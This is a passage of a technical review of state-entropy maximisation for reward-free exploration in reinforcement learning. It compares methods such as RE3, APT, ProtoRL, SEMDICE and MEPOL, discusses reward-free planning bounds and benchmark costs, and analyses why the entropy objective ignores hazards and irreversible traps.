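Seo and colleagues tested the encoders on Hopper by training agents for 500,000 steps without a task reward. They then estimated the entropy of the robot's true physical state, which the agents had never seen. Random features led to higher entropy than contrastive features or features trained to predict the robot's actions. The test covers one robot, three runs and simple images. They suggest that an encoder trained in advance and then frozen may work better in more complex scenes. Training one on ordinary photographs did not help in their experiments, probably because photographs look so different from simulator images. Neither paper compares RE3 with ProtoRL.

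The methods also differ in when they use the entropy reward:

| Method | Distance measured between | Separate exploration phase | Bonus during the task phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPOL | Chosen state variables | Yes | No |
| APT | Contrastive features | Yes | No |
| ProtoRL | Features learned with prototypes | Yes | Yes, with a weight of 0.2 |
| RE3 | Fixed random features | Optional | Yes, usually with a falling weight |

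Seo and colleagues designed RE3 mainly as a bonus for an agent that already has a task. They multiply the bonus's weight by 1 − ρ at each step, so with ρ = 0.00001 it falls to about 37 per cent of its initial value after 100,000 steps. Results from that setting do not show how well RE3 works as a separate phase. ProtoRL freezes its encoder and prototypes when the task arrives but continues to reward distance, so its task results reflect both phases.

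### A reward that changes as the agent learns

A nearest-neighbour reward falls as the agent visits a place more often, because the gaps between recorded states shrink. The reward must fall for the agent to move on. But standard algorithms assume that the same action in the same state always earns the same reward on average. They estimate each state's *value*, the future reward available from it, and move that estimate a little towards each new observation.

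*Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) lists two consequences. Learning takes more data because the value estimate has to track a changing target, and the estimate still includes the bonus for a new area after the area is no longer new. Suppose the reward for the office has dropped from 1 to 0.1, and each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the current reward. After ten updates the estimate is still 0.41, so the robot keeps returning to the office.

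If the encoder is still training, the reward can also change when the agent has not visited anything new, because the features change. APT recomputes the reward each time it draws an old transition, so it never trains on outdated rewards, although its value estimates can still be out of date. RE3's fixed encoder keeps the features constant, but new visits still change the reward.

*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) attributes the difficulty to missing information, since the agent gets different rewards for the same state and cannot tell why. Its method, SOFE, adds the statistics behind the reward to the network's input. In the four-room building, the robot would receive its position and its visit count for each room. The reward is then a fixed function of what the robot observes, so the policy can learn to head for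 the least-visited room. The counts also give the policy a form of memory, which helps when the robot has only one run.

The network has to learn from a larger input, and someone must supply the counts whenever the policy runs. A nearest-neighbour reward is harder to summarise because it depends on thousands of stored states. Creus Castanyer and colleagues report that SOFE improved exploration with several kinds of bonus, including state entropy. But they estimated entropy by fitting a normal distribution, whose entropy depends only on its variance, to the visited states. By that estimate, a robot that spent half its time at each end of a corridor would score 0.55 nats higher than one that covered the corridor evenly. Their result is therefore better evidence that showing the agent its statistics helps than that it makes coverage more even.

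A more basic problem is that the replay buffer holds states visited by many earlier policies, so it does not show which states the current policy visits. *SEMDICE* points out that APT and ProtoRL therefore raise the entropy of the buffer rather than that of the current policy. RE3 also looks for neighbours in the buffer, so the same objection applies to it. If a buffer of a million steps is split evenly between the four rooms, all four give about the same reward, and a policy that stays in the charging room gets as much as one that visits every room. After 10,000 more steps there, the charging room's share of the buffer has risen only from 25 to 25.7 per cent. An operator who keeps the policy may therefore get a robot that stays in one room.

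### SEMDICE: choosing the distribution first

Lee, Sun and Abbeel designed SEMDICE to find a single policy with high state entropy from data that other policies may have collected. Like Hazan and colleagues, they use the fact that entropy is concave in the state distribution though not in the policy. Their derivation has five steps:

1. Choose a share d(s, a) for each state-action pair so as to maximise the state entropy minus α times a divergence from the recorded data. The shares must satisfy the same flow equation as in small environments.
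2. Attach a price to each constraint, a standard technique in optimisation. The price ν(s) belongs to the flow equation. The price μ(s) belongs to the rule that the shares of the actions in state s must add up to the share of s.
3. For given prices, solve for the shares. The best share for a state is exp(−μ(s) − 1), so μ(s) = −ln d(s) − 1.
4. Put these solutions back into the objective. What remains is a single convex minimisation over μ and ν, which has no local minimum worse than the best one.
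5. Use the prices to work out how much more or less often each action should occur than it does in the data.

The price μ(s) in step 3 is the entropy reward from Hazan and colleagues' algorithm, and ν(s) behaves like the value of a state. SEMDICE therefore finds the reward and the values together, whereas the other methods recompute the reward after each change of policy. The quantity that decides whether an action should become more common is its *advantage*,

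e(s, a) = μ(s) + γ E[ν(s′)] − ν(s),

which is the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. For the divergence used in the experiments, the ratio of an action's new share to its old one is 1 + e/α if the advantage is positive and exp(e/α) if it is negative. With α = 0.5, an advantage of 0.5 doubles the share, and an advantage of −0.5 cuts it to 37 per cent. If the data contain two such actions equally often in some state, the new policy chooses them with probabilities of 84 and 16 per cent.

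For continuous states, *SEMDICE* must approximate several of these steps. It represents μ and ν with neural networks and replaces a sum over all states with a nearest-neighbour density estimate. It also uses a single recorded next state in place of the average over possible next states, which introduces a bias unless transitions are deterministic. The problem is no longer convex when the unknowns are network parameters, and Lee, Sun and Abbeel leave a proof of convergence to future work.

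Lee, Sun and Abbeel's clearest results come from 100 random environments with 20 states and 4 actions. SEMDICE was the only method in the main comparison whose policy converged to the maximum state entropy. A reward of −ln d(s) computed from the buffer brought the buffer's entropy close to the maximum, but not the policy's, as expected from the objection to APT and ProtoRL. They also mention a policy gradient method that used only fresh data. It came close to the maximum with a carefully chosen learning rate, but needed a hundred times as many samples.

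SEMDICE also found the best policy when a random policy had collected all the data. This test was probably easy, since random actions are likely to reach all 20 states. In the 100-cell corridor, random actions would rarely get near the far end, and SEMDICE cannot increase the share of a state that is missing from the data. It normally avoids this problem by adding data from its current policy as it trains.

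Lee, Sun and Abbeel saved each policy on MountainCar after 10,000, 100,000 and 200,000 steps and counted its visits on a 51 by 51 grid. SEMDICE's coverage grew and then settled, while the policies of APT, ProtoRL and MEPOL kept changing. The comparison puts MEPOL at a disadvantage, because Mutti and colleagues trained it for 5 million steps on a similar version of the problem. It shows that SEMDICE learns faster, but not what coverage MEPOL would eventually have reached.

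The largest test used two walking robots and a robotic arm, with 2 million steps of exploration for each. *SEMDICE* reports the highest nearest-neighbour entropy on all three, although a figure caption describes its entropy on the four-legged robot as only "close to maximum". On the two-legged walker, SEMDICE reached a high entropy within 100,000 steps, a level that ProtoRL matched only after nearly 2 million. All these agents observed physical variables such as joint positions rather than learned features, so the circular problem has not yet arisen for SEMDICE. Lee, Sun and Abbeel plan to add learned features for images.

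### Newer methods and altered baselines

The 2021 methods are still used as baselines, but not always in their original form. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, from October 2026, includes versions of RE3, APT and ProtoRL. Its RE3 applies the random encoder to features from the policy network and recomputes the stored features after each round of data collection, so the distance between two states can change during training. The original RE3 used a fixed encoder to prevent this. Its ProtoRL keeps old features in the queue when the encoder changes, so it compares features from different versions of the encoder. A poor score for either of these two versions may not apply to the original method.

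Adamczyk and colleagues tested EVE only on small grid worlds. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents another 2026 method, C-TeC, which works on simulated robots but has a different objective. It rewards the agent for actions whose later consequences are hard to predict. C-TeC trains one encoder for the current state and action and another for a state that occurs later in the same trajectory. Training pushes the two sets of features together if the states come from the same trajectory and apart otherwise. The intrinsic reward is the remaining distance between them.

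C-TeC achieved the best state coverage in Mohamed and colleagues' comparisons, which included mazes for the ant and the humanoid, object manipulation and a survival game. Adding random noise to the observations did not reduce its performance, because noise that is independent at every step does not help the encoders match states from the same trajectory.

However, it does not maximise state entropy. With perfect encoders, the expected reward would be minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the distribution of states that follow an action to the distribution of all later states in the buffer. Suppose the four rooms make up 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 of those later states. An action followed by the rooms in the same proportions would receive a reward of 0, the highest possible, while an action followed by all four rooms equally would receive −0.43. Mohamed and colleagues find that the encoders'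 errors are an important reason the method works, since they raise the reward wherever the agent cannot yet predict what comes next. In a simplified analysis, they also find that the distribution of visited states generally keeps changing as training continues. An operator who wants to keep only the final policy would therefore have to measure that policy's own coverage.

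## Using the exploration phase once the task is known

Once the reward is known, an agent can reuse the policy from the exploration phase, the recorded steps, or the encoder that turns camera images into features. Few methods keep all three; MEPOL, for example, keeps the policy and discards the steps. Each option can fail differently, and each has to save enough interactions in the task phase to justify those used for exploration.

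### Starting from the exploration policy

The most common choice is *fine-tuning*, in which the learner copies the exploration policy's network weights and continues training them on the task reward. The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (*URLB*; Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) works this way. Its task phase starts with the policy, encoder and *critic* (the network that estimates future reward) from the exploration phase, but with an empty replay buffer.

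The critic can hinder fine-tuning because it has learned to predict intrinsic reward. Suppose the robot received about 1 per step while exploring. With γ = 0.99, its critic predicts a discounted future reward of about 100 in every state. If the task gives a reward of 1 for reaching the parcel and then ends, no state has a value above 1, so fine-tuning has to remove almost all of the critic's estimate. Liu and Abbeel report that fine-tuning APT works best when the two rewards have a similar scale. They suspect that a mismatch explains APT's weaker results in games with frequent rewards.

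Fine-tuning can also erase the exploratory behaviour. Suppose the office holds a parcel worth 0.1 and the store room one worth 1. If the robot finds the office parcel first, each update makes the route to the office more likely, and the robot may stop visiting the store room before it finds the better parcel. Liu and Abbeel warn that fine-tuning the whole network risks this kind of forgetting, but do not measure it. They suggest leaving the old network unchanged and combining it with a new one. A simpler precaution is to save a copy of the exploration policy and run it in some of the task episodes.

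### Keeping only the features

The learner can instead keep the encoder and start with a new policy and critic. This avoids the mismatch in reward scale, but the agent acts at random again, so a sparse reward is as hard to find as before. The features may also lack information the task needs. APT trains its encoder to give an image the same features after a change of colour, which could be a problem if the robot must fetch the red parcel and leave the blue one.

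Liu and Abbeel tested this option on five Atari games by resetting the final layers of APT's policy and critic before the task phase. For two of the games, the table compares the results with those of DrQ, the algorithm APT builds on, trained without an exploration phase.

| Game | Whole network kept | Final layers reset | DrQ from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 2,615 | 1,755 | 771 |
| Ms Pacman | 2,827 | 1,725 | 961 |

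The features alone gave about half of the improvement over DrQ on Alien and two fifths on Ms Pacman. The comparison used only three runs per game. (On a third game, Qbert, the printed scores favour keeping the whole network by a factor of eight, but the table marks the reset version as the winner, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.)

### Planning on the recorded data

The third option is to keep the data and discard the policy that collected it. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) define what the data must make possible. The agent first runs a number of episodes without a reward and records every transition. It is then given a reward function, with values between 0 and 1 per step, and must compute a policy using only the recorded data. With high probability, the same data must be enough to find, for every such reward function,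 a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best.

Their algorithm meets this requirement in environments with few enough states to list:

1. For each state s and each step h of the episode, set a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. Train on this reward to get a set of policies that reach s at that step at least half as often as the best possible policy.
2. Change these policies so that they choose an action at random when they arrive.
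3. Pool the policies for all states and steps. Run one at random in each new episode, and record the transitions.
4. Estimate the transition probabilities from the recorded frequencies.
5. When a reward arrives, compute the best policy for the estimated transitions.

This takes H⁵S²A/ε² episodes for S states, A actions and a horizon of H, ignoring constants, logarithms and a smaller second term. Jin and colleagues also prove that every algorithm needs at least about H²S²A/ε² episodes in the worst case. Learning to maximise a single reward known in advance takes only about H²SA/ε², so preparing for every reward takes about S times as many episodes. This is because an agent that knows the reward only has to estimate the average value of what follows each action, while an agent that doesn't must estimate the probability of each of up to S next states, since the reward could depend on any combination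 of them.

Learning m known rewards separately takes m times as many samples as learning one, so a reward-free phase starts to need fewer samples at about S rewards, if its sample count is close to the lower bound. For a floor plan with 1,000 cells, that is about 1,000 tasks. The phase needs far fewer samples if its data only has to serve a list of N rewards. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a bound for this case that grows with S log N instead of S². The number of extra samples also depends on the type of environment. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) concludes that there is no such penalty in linear Markov decision processes, where known features describe the transitions.

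Planning on old data fails if the data lack a transition that the task needs, or if the environment has changed since the agent explored it. Mutti and colleagues kept MEPOL's policy partly because they expect such changes to degrade a policy less than a transition model. This is plausible if a desk has moved and the robot can drive around it, but they did not test their expectation.

### High entropy is not enough for planning

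As the comparison with Rényi entropy showed, Shannon entropy can stay high when the robot rarely visits one of the rooms, so a data set with nearly maximum state entropy can still fail Jin and colleagues' requirement. For example, if a robot divides its time evenly between 99 of 100 rooms and never enters the last, the entropy is only 0.01 nats below the maximum. The entropy must be within about 1/S nats of the maximum to guarantee even one visit to each of S equally accessible rooms.

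The requirement is also looser than even coverage in one respect, because it excludes states that the agent can hardly ever reach. Jin and colleagues call a state *significant* at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ, where δ = ε/(2SH²). Missing an insignificant state at one step lowers expected return by at most δH. Over S states and H steps, the total loss is at most ε/2. With 4 rooms, a horizon of 100 and ε = 1, δ is 1 in 80,000, so the data need not cover a cupboard that opens once in a million episodes. The agent must visit each significant state roughly in proportion to how often the best policy for reaching it would.

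Jin and colleagues compare their algorithm with that of Hazan and colleagues, but they use the average of ln d(s) over all states as the objective instead of Shannon entropy. This average falls without limit as any state's share approaches zero, so it penalises a missed state far more heavily than Shannon entropy does. Coming within about 1/S of the objective's maximum guarantees the coverage they need. The number of episodes then grows with S⁵, compared with S² in the leading term for their own algorithm. They state that S⁵ is sufficient but may not be necessary. The comparison therefore does not show how well a policy with high Shannon entropy would do.

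*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) presents an algorithm that targets planning error directly, by reducing the error in the estimated value of any policy under any reward. An operator who intends to use the data for planning should prefer this objective to state entropy, at least when there are few enough states to list.

### MEPOL on sparse-reward tasks

Mutti and colleagues tested whether MEPOL's policy is a good starting point for TRPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm with no special exploration method. The rewards were sparse. On the four-room map, the agent earned a reward of 1 for coming within 0.1 units of a goal, and there were three different goals. The ant had to turn over from its back, jump higher than three units, or move more than seven units from its starting point. The humanoid had to stand up from the ground.

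Over eight runs per task, TRPO starting from the MEPOL policy learned much faster than five algorithms starting from random policies: TRPO, Soft Actor-Critic, and three that add an exploration bonus to the task reward. Most of those five made little progress. On the first ant task, the MEPOL policy needed no further training because it already turned the ant over.

This is good evidence that the exploration policy helps once it has been trained. However, the learning curves start at the task phase, so they leave out MEPOL's 20 million exploration steps with the ant. For turning over, the task phase lasted 2.5 million steps, so the agent with the MEPOL policy had nine times as much total experience as TRPO from scratch. For jumping, the task phase lasted 50 million steps, and the ratio was only 1.4. Extra steps might not have helped learners that never reached the goal, but the experiment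 does not test this.

The tasks also suited MEPOL's exploration training. Its entropy estimate for the ant included the torso's height and orientation, so the training had already encouraged jumping and turning over. A task such as keeping a steady speed, which depends on a variable outside the estimate, would be a harder test.

### APT after 250 million steps

Liu and Abbeel gave APT 250 million steps without reward on each Atari game, then 100,000 steps with the game's score as the reward. They scale the results so that random play is 0 and an expert human is 100. The table covers 26 games and includes SPR, an algorithm that learns to predict its own future features and has no exploration phase.

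| Algorithm | Steps without reward | Steps with reward | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 0 | 100,000 | 26.8 | 35.7 |
| SPR | 0 | 100,000 | 41.5 | 70.4 |
| APT | 250 million | 100,000 | 47.5 | 69.6 |

APT clearly improves on DrQ, although the table implies a 77 per cent rise in the median and the text gives 54 per cent. But SPR nearly matches APT's median and slightly exceeds its mean with about 1/2,500 of the total interactions. Each game has only one score to maximise, so the exploration phase cannot be reused for several tasks. The result is therefore a weak argument for exploring first if the aim is to play one of these games well.

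A smaller test gives better evidence for the entropy reward itself. On Ms Pacman, Liu and Abbeel trained one agent with APT's reward and another with a constant reward for staying alive, for 5 million steps each. The APT agent visited nearly 27 times as many distinct game states. Before any training on the score, it averaged 687 points, while the other agent averaged 364.

On simulated robots, after 5 million steps of exploration, APT learned every task faster than DrQ trained from scratch and faster than an agent that used a count-based novelty bonus. That agent had also explored for 5 million steps without a task reward, so the result favours APT's reward over the count-based one, but it does not compare a separate exploration phase with a bonus added during the task.

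### The 2021 benchmark and SEMDICE

Laskin and colleagues' benchmark compares eight exploration methods on three simulated robots (a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robotic arm), with four tasks for each robot. Every agent explores for 2 million steps and then has 100,000 steps to learn a task. The benchmark divides each agent's score by that of an agent trained on the task reward for 2 million steps.

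The best methods reached 40 to 70 per cent. This comparison nearly accounts for the steps spent on exploration, since the agent that explored first used 2.1 million steps in total and the agent that had the reward from the start used 2 million. For a single task, having the reward from the start was clearly better. Across the four tasks of one robot, however, sharing one exploration phase brings the total to 2.4 million steps, compared with 8 million for four separate full runs.

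Exploring first did not always beat starting from random weights. When agents observed physical variables, the random start was competitive with most methods, although Laskin and colleagues name APT and ProtoRL as the leaders. When agents observed camera images, APT scored below the random start on all twelve tasks after a million exploration steps. The benchmark's APT learns its features by predicting transitions and actions, whereas the original uses contrastive learning, so the original might have done better. After 2 million steps, ProtoRL beat the random start on all four walker tasks but trailed it on all four tasks for the four-legged robot.

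More exploration did not reliably help either. In 9 of 18 comparisons, each averaged over a group of methods, scores stayed flat or fell as the exploration phase grew longer. Laskin and colleagues do not establish the cause. One possible cause is the swing between regions described earlier, since a policy saved at an arbitrary moment may cover only part of the environment.

Later work has surpassed these scores. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports near-optimal results from images with a method that learns a model of the environment. It also warns that the environment is almost identical in both phases, which makes the benchmark easier for such methods. Methods of this kind still benefited from exploration in a second test with visual changes and disturbances.

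*SEMDICE* used the benchmark's procedure in 2025, with ten runs per task and smaller networks for every method. SEMDICE adapted to the tasks better than the other entropy-based methods and those that reward prediction errors, but worse than CIC, which learns a set of distinct skills. SEMDICE also had the highest state entropy on these robots. Higher entropy therefore went with better task results among the entropy-based methods, but the policy with the highest entropy was not the best starting point overall. All the methods explored for the same 2 million steps, so their ranking is fair, but it doesn't show whether those steps were worthwhile.

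### When exploring first pays off

The comparisons treat the cost of exploration differently:

| Comparison | Steps with exploration phase | Steps for the alternative | Exploration counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPOL, turning the ant over | 20 million + 2.5 million | 2.5 million | No |
| MEPOL, making the ant jump | 20 million + 50 million | 50 million | No |
| APT and DrQ on Atari | 250 million + 0.1 million | 0.1 million | No |
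| Benchmark, against a random start | 2 million + 0.1 million | 0.1 million | No |
| Benchmark, against full training | 2 million + 0.1 million | 2 million | Nearly |

Leaving exploration out of the budget makes sense only if steps without a reward have no downside. Laskin and colleagues assume this when they give their agents unlimited interaction before the task.

If every step costs the same, the calculation is simple. Let E be the number of exploration steps and F the number of steps each task takes afterwards. Let C be the number of steps per task that the best alternative needs to reach the same score. For m tasks, exploring first saves interactions if

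E + mF < mC, or m > E/(C − F), provided C is larger than F.

The benchmark has 2 million exploration steps and 100,000 steps for each task. Suppose an agent with an exploration bonus could match the score in 500,000 steps per task. The separate exploration phase would then use fewer steps in total from the sixth task onwards. If the bonus agent needed 1.5 million steps per task, the exploration phase would save steps from the second task. If the bonus agent never found the reward, a single task would justify any exploration phase that led to success.

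Task steps may also take more effort than exploration steps, for example when a person has to judge each outcome. If they take ten times as much, the required number of tasks falls by a factor of ten, so a single task would be enough in the first example.

An exploration bonus during the task is usually better than a separate exploration phase when there is one task, its reward is already known, and the agent can find some reward early. The agent then learns which areas matter and need not cover the rest of the environment. The bonus also keeps it exploring after it first finds a reward, when a fine-tuned policy might stop. A separate phase makes more sense when many tasks will share one stable environment, or when the reward is so sparse that agents using a bonus never reach it. The two can also be combined, as in ProtoRL.

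The experiments do not show how often each case arises. MEPOL's test comes closest, because three of the methods it was compared with used bonuses during the task, but none of them received the extra 20 million steps. An operator can run a fairer test on a representative task with two agents. One explores for E steps and then trains on the task for F steps, while the other trains on the task with a bonus for all E + F steps.

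## Why maximising state entropy ignores danger

The break-even formula for exploring first gives a step into the office and a step down the stairwell the same weight. State entropy also ignores the difference in danger, and more training can't correct this because the fault is in the objective. Entropies in this section are in nats.

### Relabelling the rooms

Each state s can be given a label c(s), equal to 1 if the state is dangerous and 0 if it is harmless. The starting state, transition probabilities and horizon determine which state distributions the agent can produce, and the probability of each state in a distribution determines its entropy. The labels affect neither, so changing them does not change the objective or its optimum. Four rooms can be labelled in 16 ways, and the same policy is optimal for all of them, whether every room is safe or only the charging room is.

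Some harm changes the transition probabilities. If a fall breaks a wheel, the robot can no longer reach the other rooms, and the optimal policy reflects this lost mobility. It doesn't reflect the repair bill, or harm that leaves the robot mobile, such as running over someone's foot. Adding a damage sensor to the variables whose entropy is maximised makes the problem worse, because covering states evenly then includes visiting every level of damage.

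Even coverage can be justified when nobody knows which states are dangerous. If two of ten are, it gives the smallest worst-case share of dangerous visits, 20 per cent. But operators usually know more. The robot starts somewhere safe, and places it has used for months are probably safe too, so unfamiliar states are more likely to be dangerous than familiar ones.

An operator who knows where the stairs are can specify a target distribution that gives them a small share of the visits. The algorithm of Hazan and colleagues can also minimise the divergence from such a target. The information about the stairs has to come from the operator, because the entropy of the visits does not contain it.

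### Ten states, two of them hazardous

Suppose that an agent can move from any of ten states to any other in one step, that two of the states are hazardous, and that an episode has 100 steps. The maximum state entropy is ln 10, or 2.30, and the agent reaches it by spending ten steps in each state. An optimal agent therefore spends 20 steps of every episode in the hazards. A policy that never enters them can reach an entropy of at most ln 8, or 2.08.

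Before the agent reaches the optimum, the intrinsic reward encourages it to visit any hazard it has visited less than the safe states. Such rewards are meant to work this way. *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes high rewards for less visited states as a requirement of exploration without a task.

The number of unsafe steps also depends on how finely the operator divides the environment. If the map splits each of the two hazards into five cells but keeps the eight safe states whole, ten of the 18 cells are hazardous, and the optimal policy spends 56 per cent of its time in them. With continuous variables, an even distribution gives each region a share of time proportional to its volume. A walking robot would then spend more time lying on the ground than standing, because there are many more ways to lie than to stand.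 MEPOL's simulated ant learned to right itself because even coverage required time spent upside down, but a real robot would have to fall before each attempt to practise this.

### A hazard with no way back

Now suppose that only one of the ten states is hazardous, but the agent can never leave it. Compare two policies over 100 steps, counting from the first move. In every episode, the first policy spends ten steps in each safe state and then enters the hazard. The second enters the hazard on its first move in one episode out of ten, and in the rest it divides its time evenly among the nine safe states.

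| | Enters after 90 steps, every episode | Enters at once, one episode in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits in the hazard | 10% | 10% |
| Share in each safe state | 10% | 10% |
| State entropy | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Average entropy within one episode | 2.30 | 1.98 |
| Episodes that end in ruin | 100% | 10% |

Both policies reach the maximum state entropy, but the first destroys the robot ten times as often. The state distribution averages over steps and episodes, so it does not show when the agent entered the hazard or in how many episodes. Mutti and colleagues say their objective favours coverage "irrespective of the state-visitation order", but ignoring the order is harmless only if the agent can undo every move.

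Ruin can be frequent even when it accounts for a small share of visits. If the robot is lost on the last step of every 100-step episode, that share is only 1 per cent. A cost of 1 for each hazardous step also fails to distinguish the two policies, since both average ten such steps per episode. A cost of 1 applied only on entry would distinguish them, because the averages would be 1 and 0.1 per episode.

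Measuring entropy within each episode makes this problem worse. The measure suits a robot that gets only one run, but here it gives 2.30 to a policy that ruins the robot in every episode and 1.98 to one that ruins it in only one episode out of ten. The safer policy scores lower because its safe episodes each miss a state.

The same problem arises in the three-state environment from Viteri and colleagues, where the optimal policy takes the lift to a random room with no exit. If one room were fatal, half of all runs would end there, and taking the lift would still be optimal.

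### How the theory assumes danger away

Mutti and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that every policy produces an *ergodic* chain of states. A chain is ergodic if the agent, following that policy, can eventually get from any state to any other, and if its visits to a state aren't confined to regular intervals. The chain then has the same long-run distribution whatever the starting state. They write that the assumption "allows us to exclude the presence of unsafe behaviors or dangerous states".

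Ergodicity excludes only some hazards. An ergodic chain can't contain a state with no exit, which rules out the irreversible hazard. But the environment with ten freely reachable states has no traps, and its optimal policy still spends 20 steps per episode in hazards. Ergodicity guarantees that a robot can leave a room and return to earlier states, but the robot may still burn its sensors or frighten a child while it is there.

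Taken literally, the assumption is also very strong. A policy that always drives north leaves the robot stuck at the north wall, so the policy's chain isn't ergodic even in a harmless building. MEPOL's policies add random noise to every action, which makes the assumption more plausible. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) uses a weaker condition, which requires only that *some* policy leads from any state to any other. A stairwell that the robot can't climb violates even this condition.

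Hazan and colleagues assume that the agent can reset after a limited number of steps, so a trap holds it only until the episode ends. Their analysis counts episodes but not repairs. If a real robot falls down the stairs, someone has to carry it back up and replace what broke, and some harm can't be undone.

Their planner for unknown transitions relies heavily on this assumption, because it gives a state the maximum reward until the agent has tried every action there at least m times. On the landing at the top of the stairs, those actions include driving over the edge, so the landing becomes known only after the agent has fallen at least m times.

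### Helicopters and Martian craters

Moldovan and Abbeel argue that ergodicity rarely holds in physical systems, although papers on exploration tend to present it as a harmless technicality. Their example is a model helicopter learning to fly. It can't recover by itself after a crash, and an exploration method that simply favours unfamiliar states would probably break it before it had learned much. A human beginner repeatedly lifts the helicopter slightly off the ground and sets it down before flying higher.

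The guarantees of good exploration don't hold when the assumption is false. Moldovan and Abbeel showed this by simulating a rover on a map of a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily get stuck in a crater. They compared ordinary exploration with versions that required a minimum probability of being able to return to the start. They scored each method by how much it had reduced uncertainty about the terrain's height after 15,000 steps.

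| Required probability of being able to return | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. Even the strictest safety requirement in the table more than doubled the score, although requiring the rover to be certain it could return made exploration impossible. On randomly generated grids with cliffs, a safety requirement also increased the share of squares the agent explored.

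The rover earned a bonus for revealing unknown terrain, not for state entropy, but both objectives favour unfamiliar states. The Mars figures show that ignoring traps can harm exploration as well as the equipment. They come from one patch of ground, though, and don't show how often a rover that accepts a 30 per cent risk would be lost.

Moldovan and Abbeel also show that a list of dangerous states isn't always enough. In one of their examples, two policies start with the same action in the same state. Under one, the agent can return with a probability of at least 0.8, while under the other it is certain to end in a state with no exit, so whether the shared action is safe depends on what the agent does next.

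### Reports of the problem in later work

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, still describe entropy maximisation research as almost exclusively unconstrained, and point out that such methods can't guarantee that an agent respects safety or resource limits. Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024), in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, similarly warn that unsupervised exploration may lead an agent into undesirable states.

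The most direct evidence comes from *CEM* (2023), in which Yang and Spaan trained MEPOL in environments with marked hazards. Their maps of the final policies show that MEPOL covered both safe and unsafe areas in a navigation task, a car in a valley and a pole balanced on a cart. Its measured costs also exceeded the safety limits. The relabelling argument predicts this result, since MEPOL never received the cost signal. Outside robotics, Yang and Spaan give the example of an agent that could cause a blackout while exploring the controls of a power network.

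*Skill discovery*, which trains a set of distinct behaviours without a task reward, has similar problems. *Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that such methods can teach robots to trip, roll, or enter pitfalls. In its tests of METRA, which rewards an agent for learning skills that lead to states many steps apart, a simulated four-legged robot learned to move mainly by rolling. METRA doesn't maximise state entropy, so this result doesn't show how often entropy-based methods lead to rolling. But neither kind of reward contains anything that favours an upright gait over a damaging one.

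### When accidents happen only in simulation

People usually defend unrestricted exploration by saying that it takes place in a simulator, where a fall down a stairwell does no damage. This is a good answer to concerns about accidents during training. If the operator keeps only the data, the falls may even be useful, because they show which actions cause a fall.

The defence fails if the operator transfers the policy to a real robot. In the ten-state example, the policy enters hazards on 20 of its first 100 real steps. The task reward can change this behaviour only after the robot has begun to act, and only if accidents reduce the reward. Yang and Spaan used MEPOL policies to guide agents on later tasks. The agents quickly learned to earn high rewards, but were not clearly safer than agents trained from scratch.

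Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, also train an exploring agent in a controlled environment that permits unsafe interactions, but they keep the safety signal during this phase because they allow no violations once the task is known. A simulator therefore makes mistakes tolerable, but the agent still needs information about which steps were mistakes. The simulator must also contain the hazard. If its designer left out the stairwell, the robot will first encounter it in the real building, as an unfamiliar state.

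### Traps and early endings

A trap stops the agent from visiting any other state, so an agent trained to cover states evenly has some reason to avoid it. In the environment with nine safe states and one trap, entering the trap on the first move of every episode gives a state entropy of zero. The objective therefore discourages entering the trap early, and it gives a walking robot that can't get up after a fall good reason to stay upright.

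The table shows how far this protection goes. Each policy divides its remaining time evenly between the safe states.

| When the agent enters the trap | Share of visits in the trap | State entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 2.20 |
| After 90 steps | 10% | 2.30 |
| After 75 steps | 25% | 2.21 |
| After 50 steps | 50% | 1.79 |
| At once | 100% | 0 |

Entering the trap after 75 steps of every episode still scores slightly higher than never entering it. The objective penalises ruin only when it takes up too much of the episode, and rewards it near the end. The agent also has to discover which state is the trap. In a simulator it can learn this from earlier episodes, but a robot with a single run learns it too late, as the Mars rover did.

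Many simulators end the episode when the agent fails. With a positive task reward, this discourages failure because the agent loses the reward from the remaining steps. In state entropy maximisation, the effect depends on how the algorithm counts visits.

Suppose the algorithm pools all the recorded states with equal weight. The agent can visit the nine safe states once each and fail on the tenth step. Each state then has a 10 per cent share, so the entropy is again 2.30, the highest possible, but the agent fails 100 times in 1,000 steps. When the trap held the agent until the end of a 100-step episode, the policy that entered after 90 steps failed only ten times in 1,000 steps, so ending episodes early has made failure ten times as frequent.

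Methods that instead add up an intrinsic reward over the episode can discourage early failure. If an ordinary step earns 2.30 and the failure state has a share of 0.1 per cent, failing earns 6.91, as much as three ordinary steps. Failing early therefore lowers the total reward, because the agent misses the rewards from later steps, but failing on the last step does not. However, the nearest-neighbour reward ln R is negative when the distance R is below 1, so an agent in a crowded region can raise its total by ending the episode. RE3's ln(1 + R) avoids this because it is never negative.

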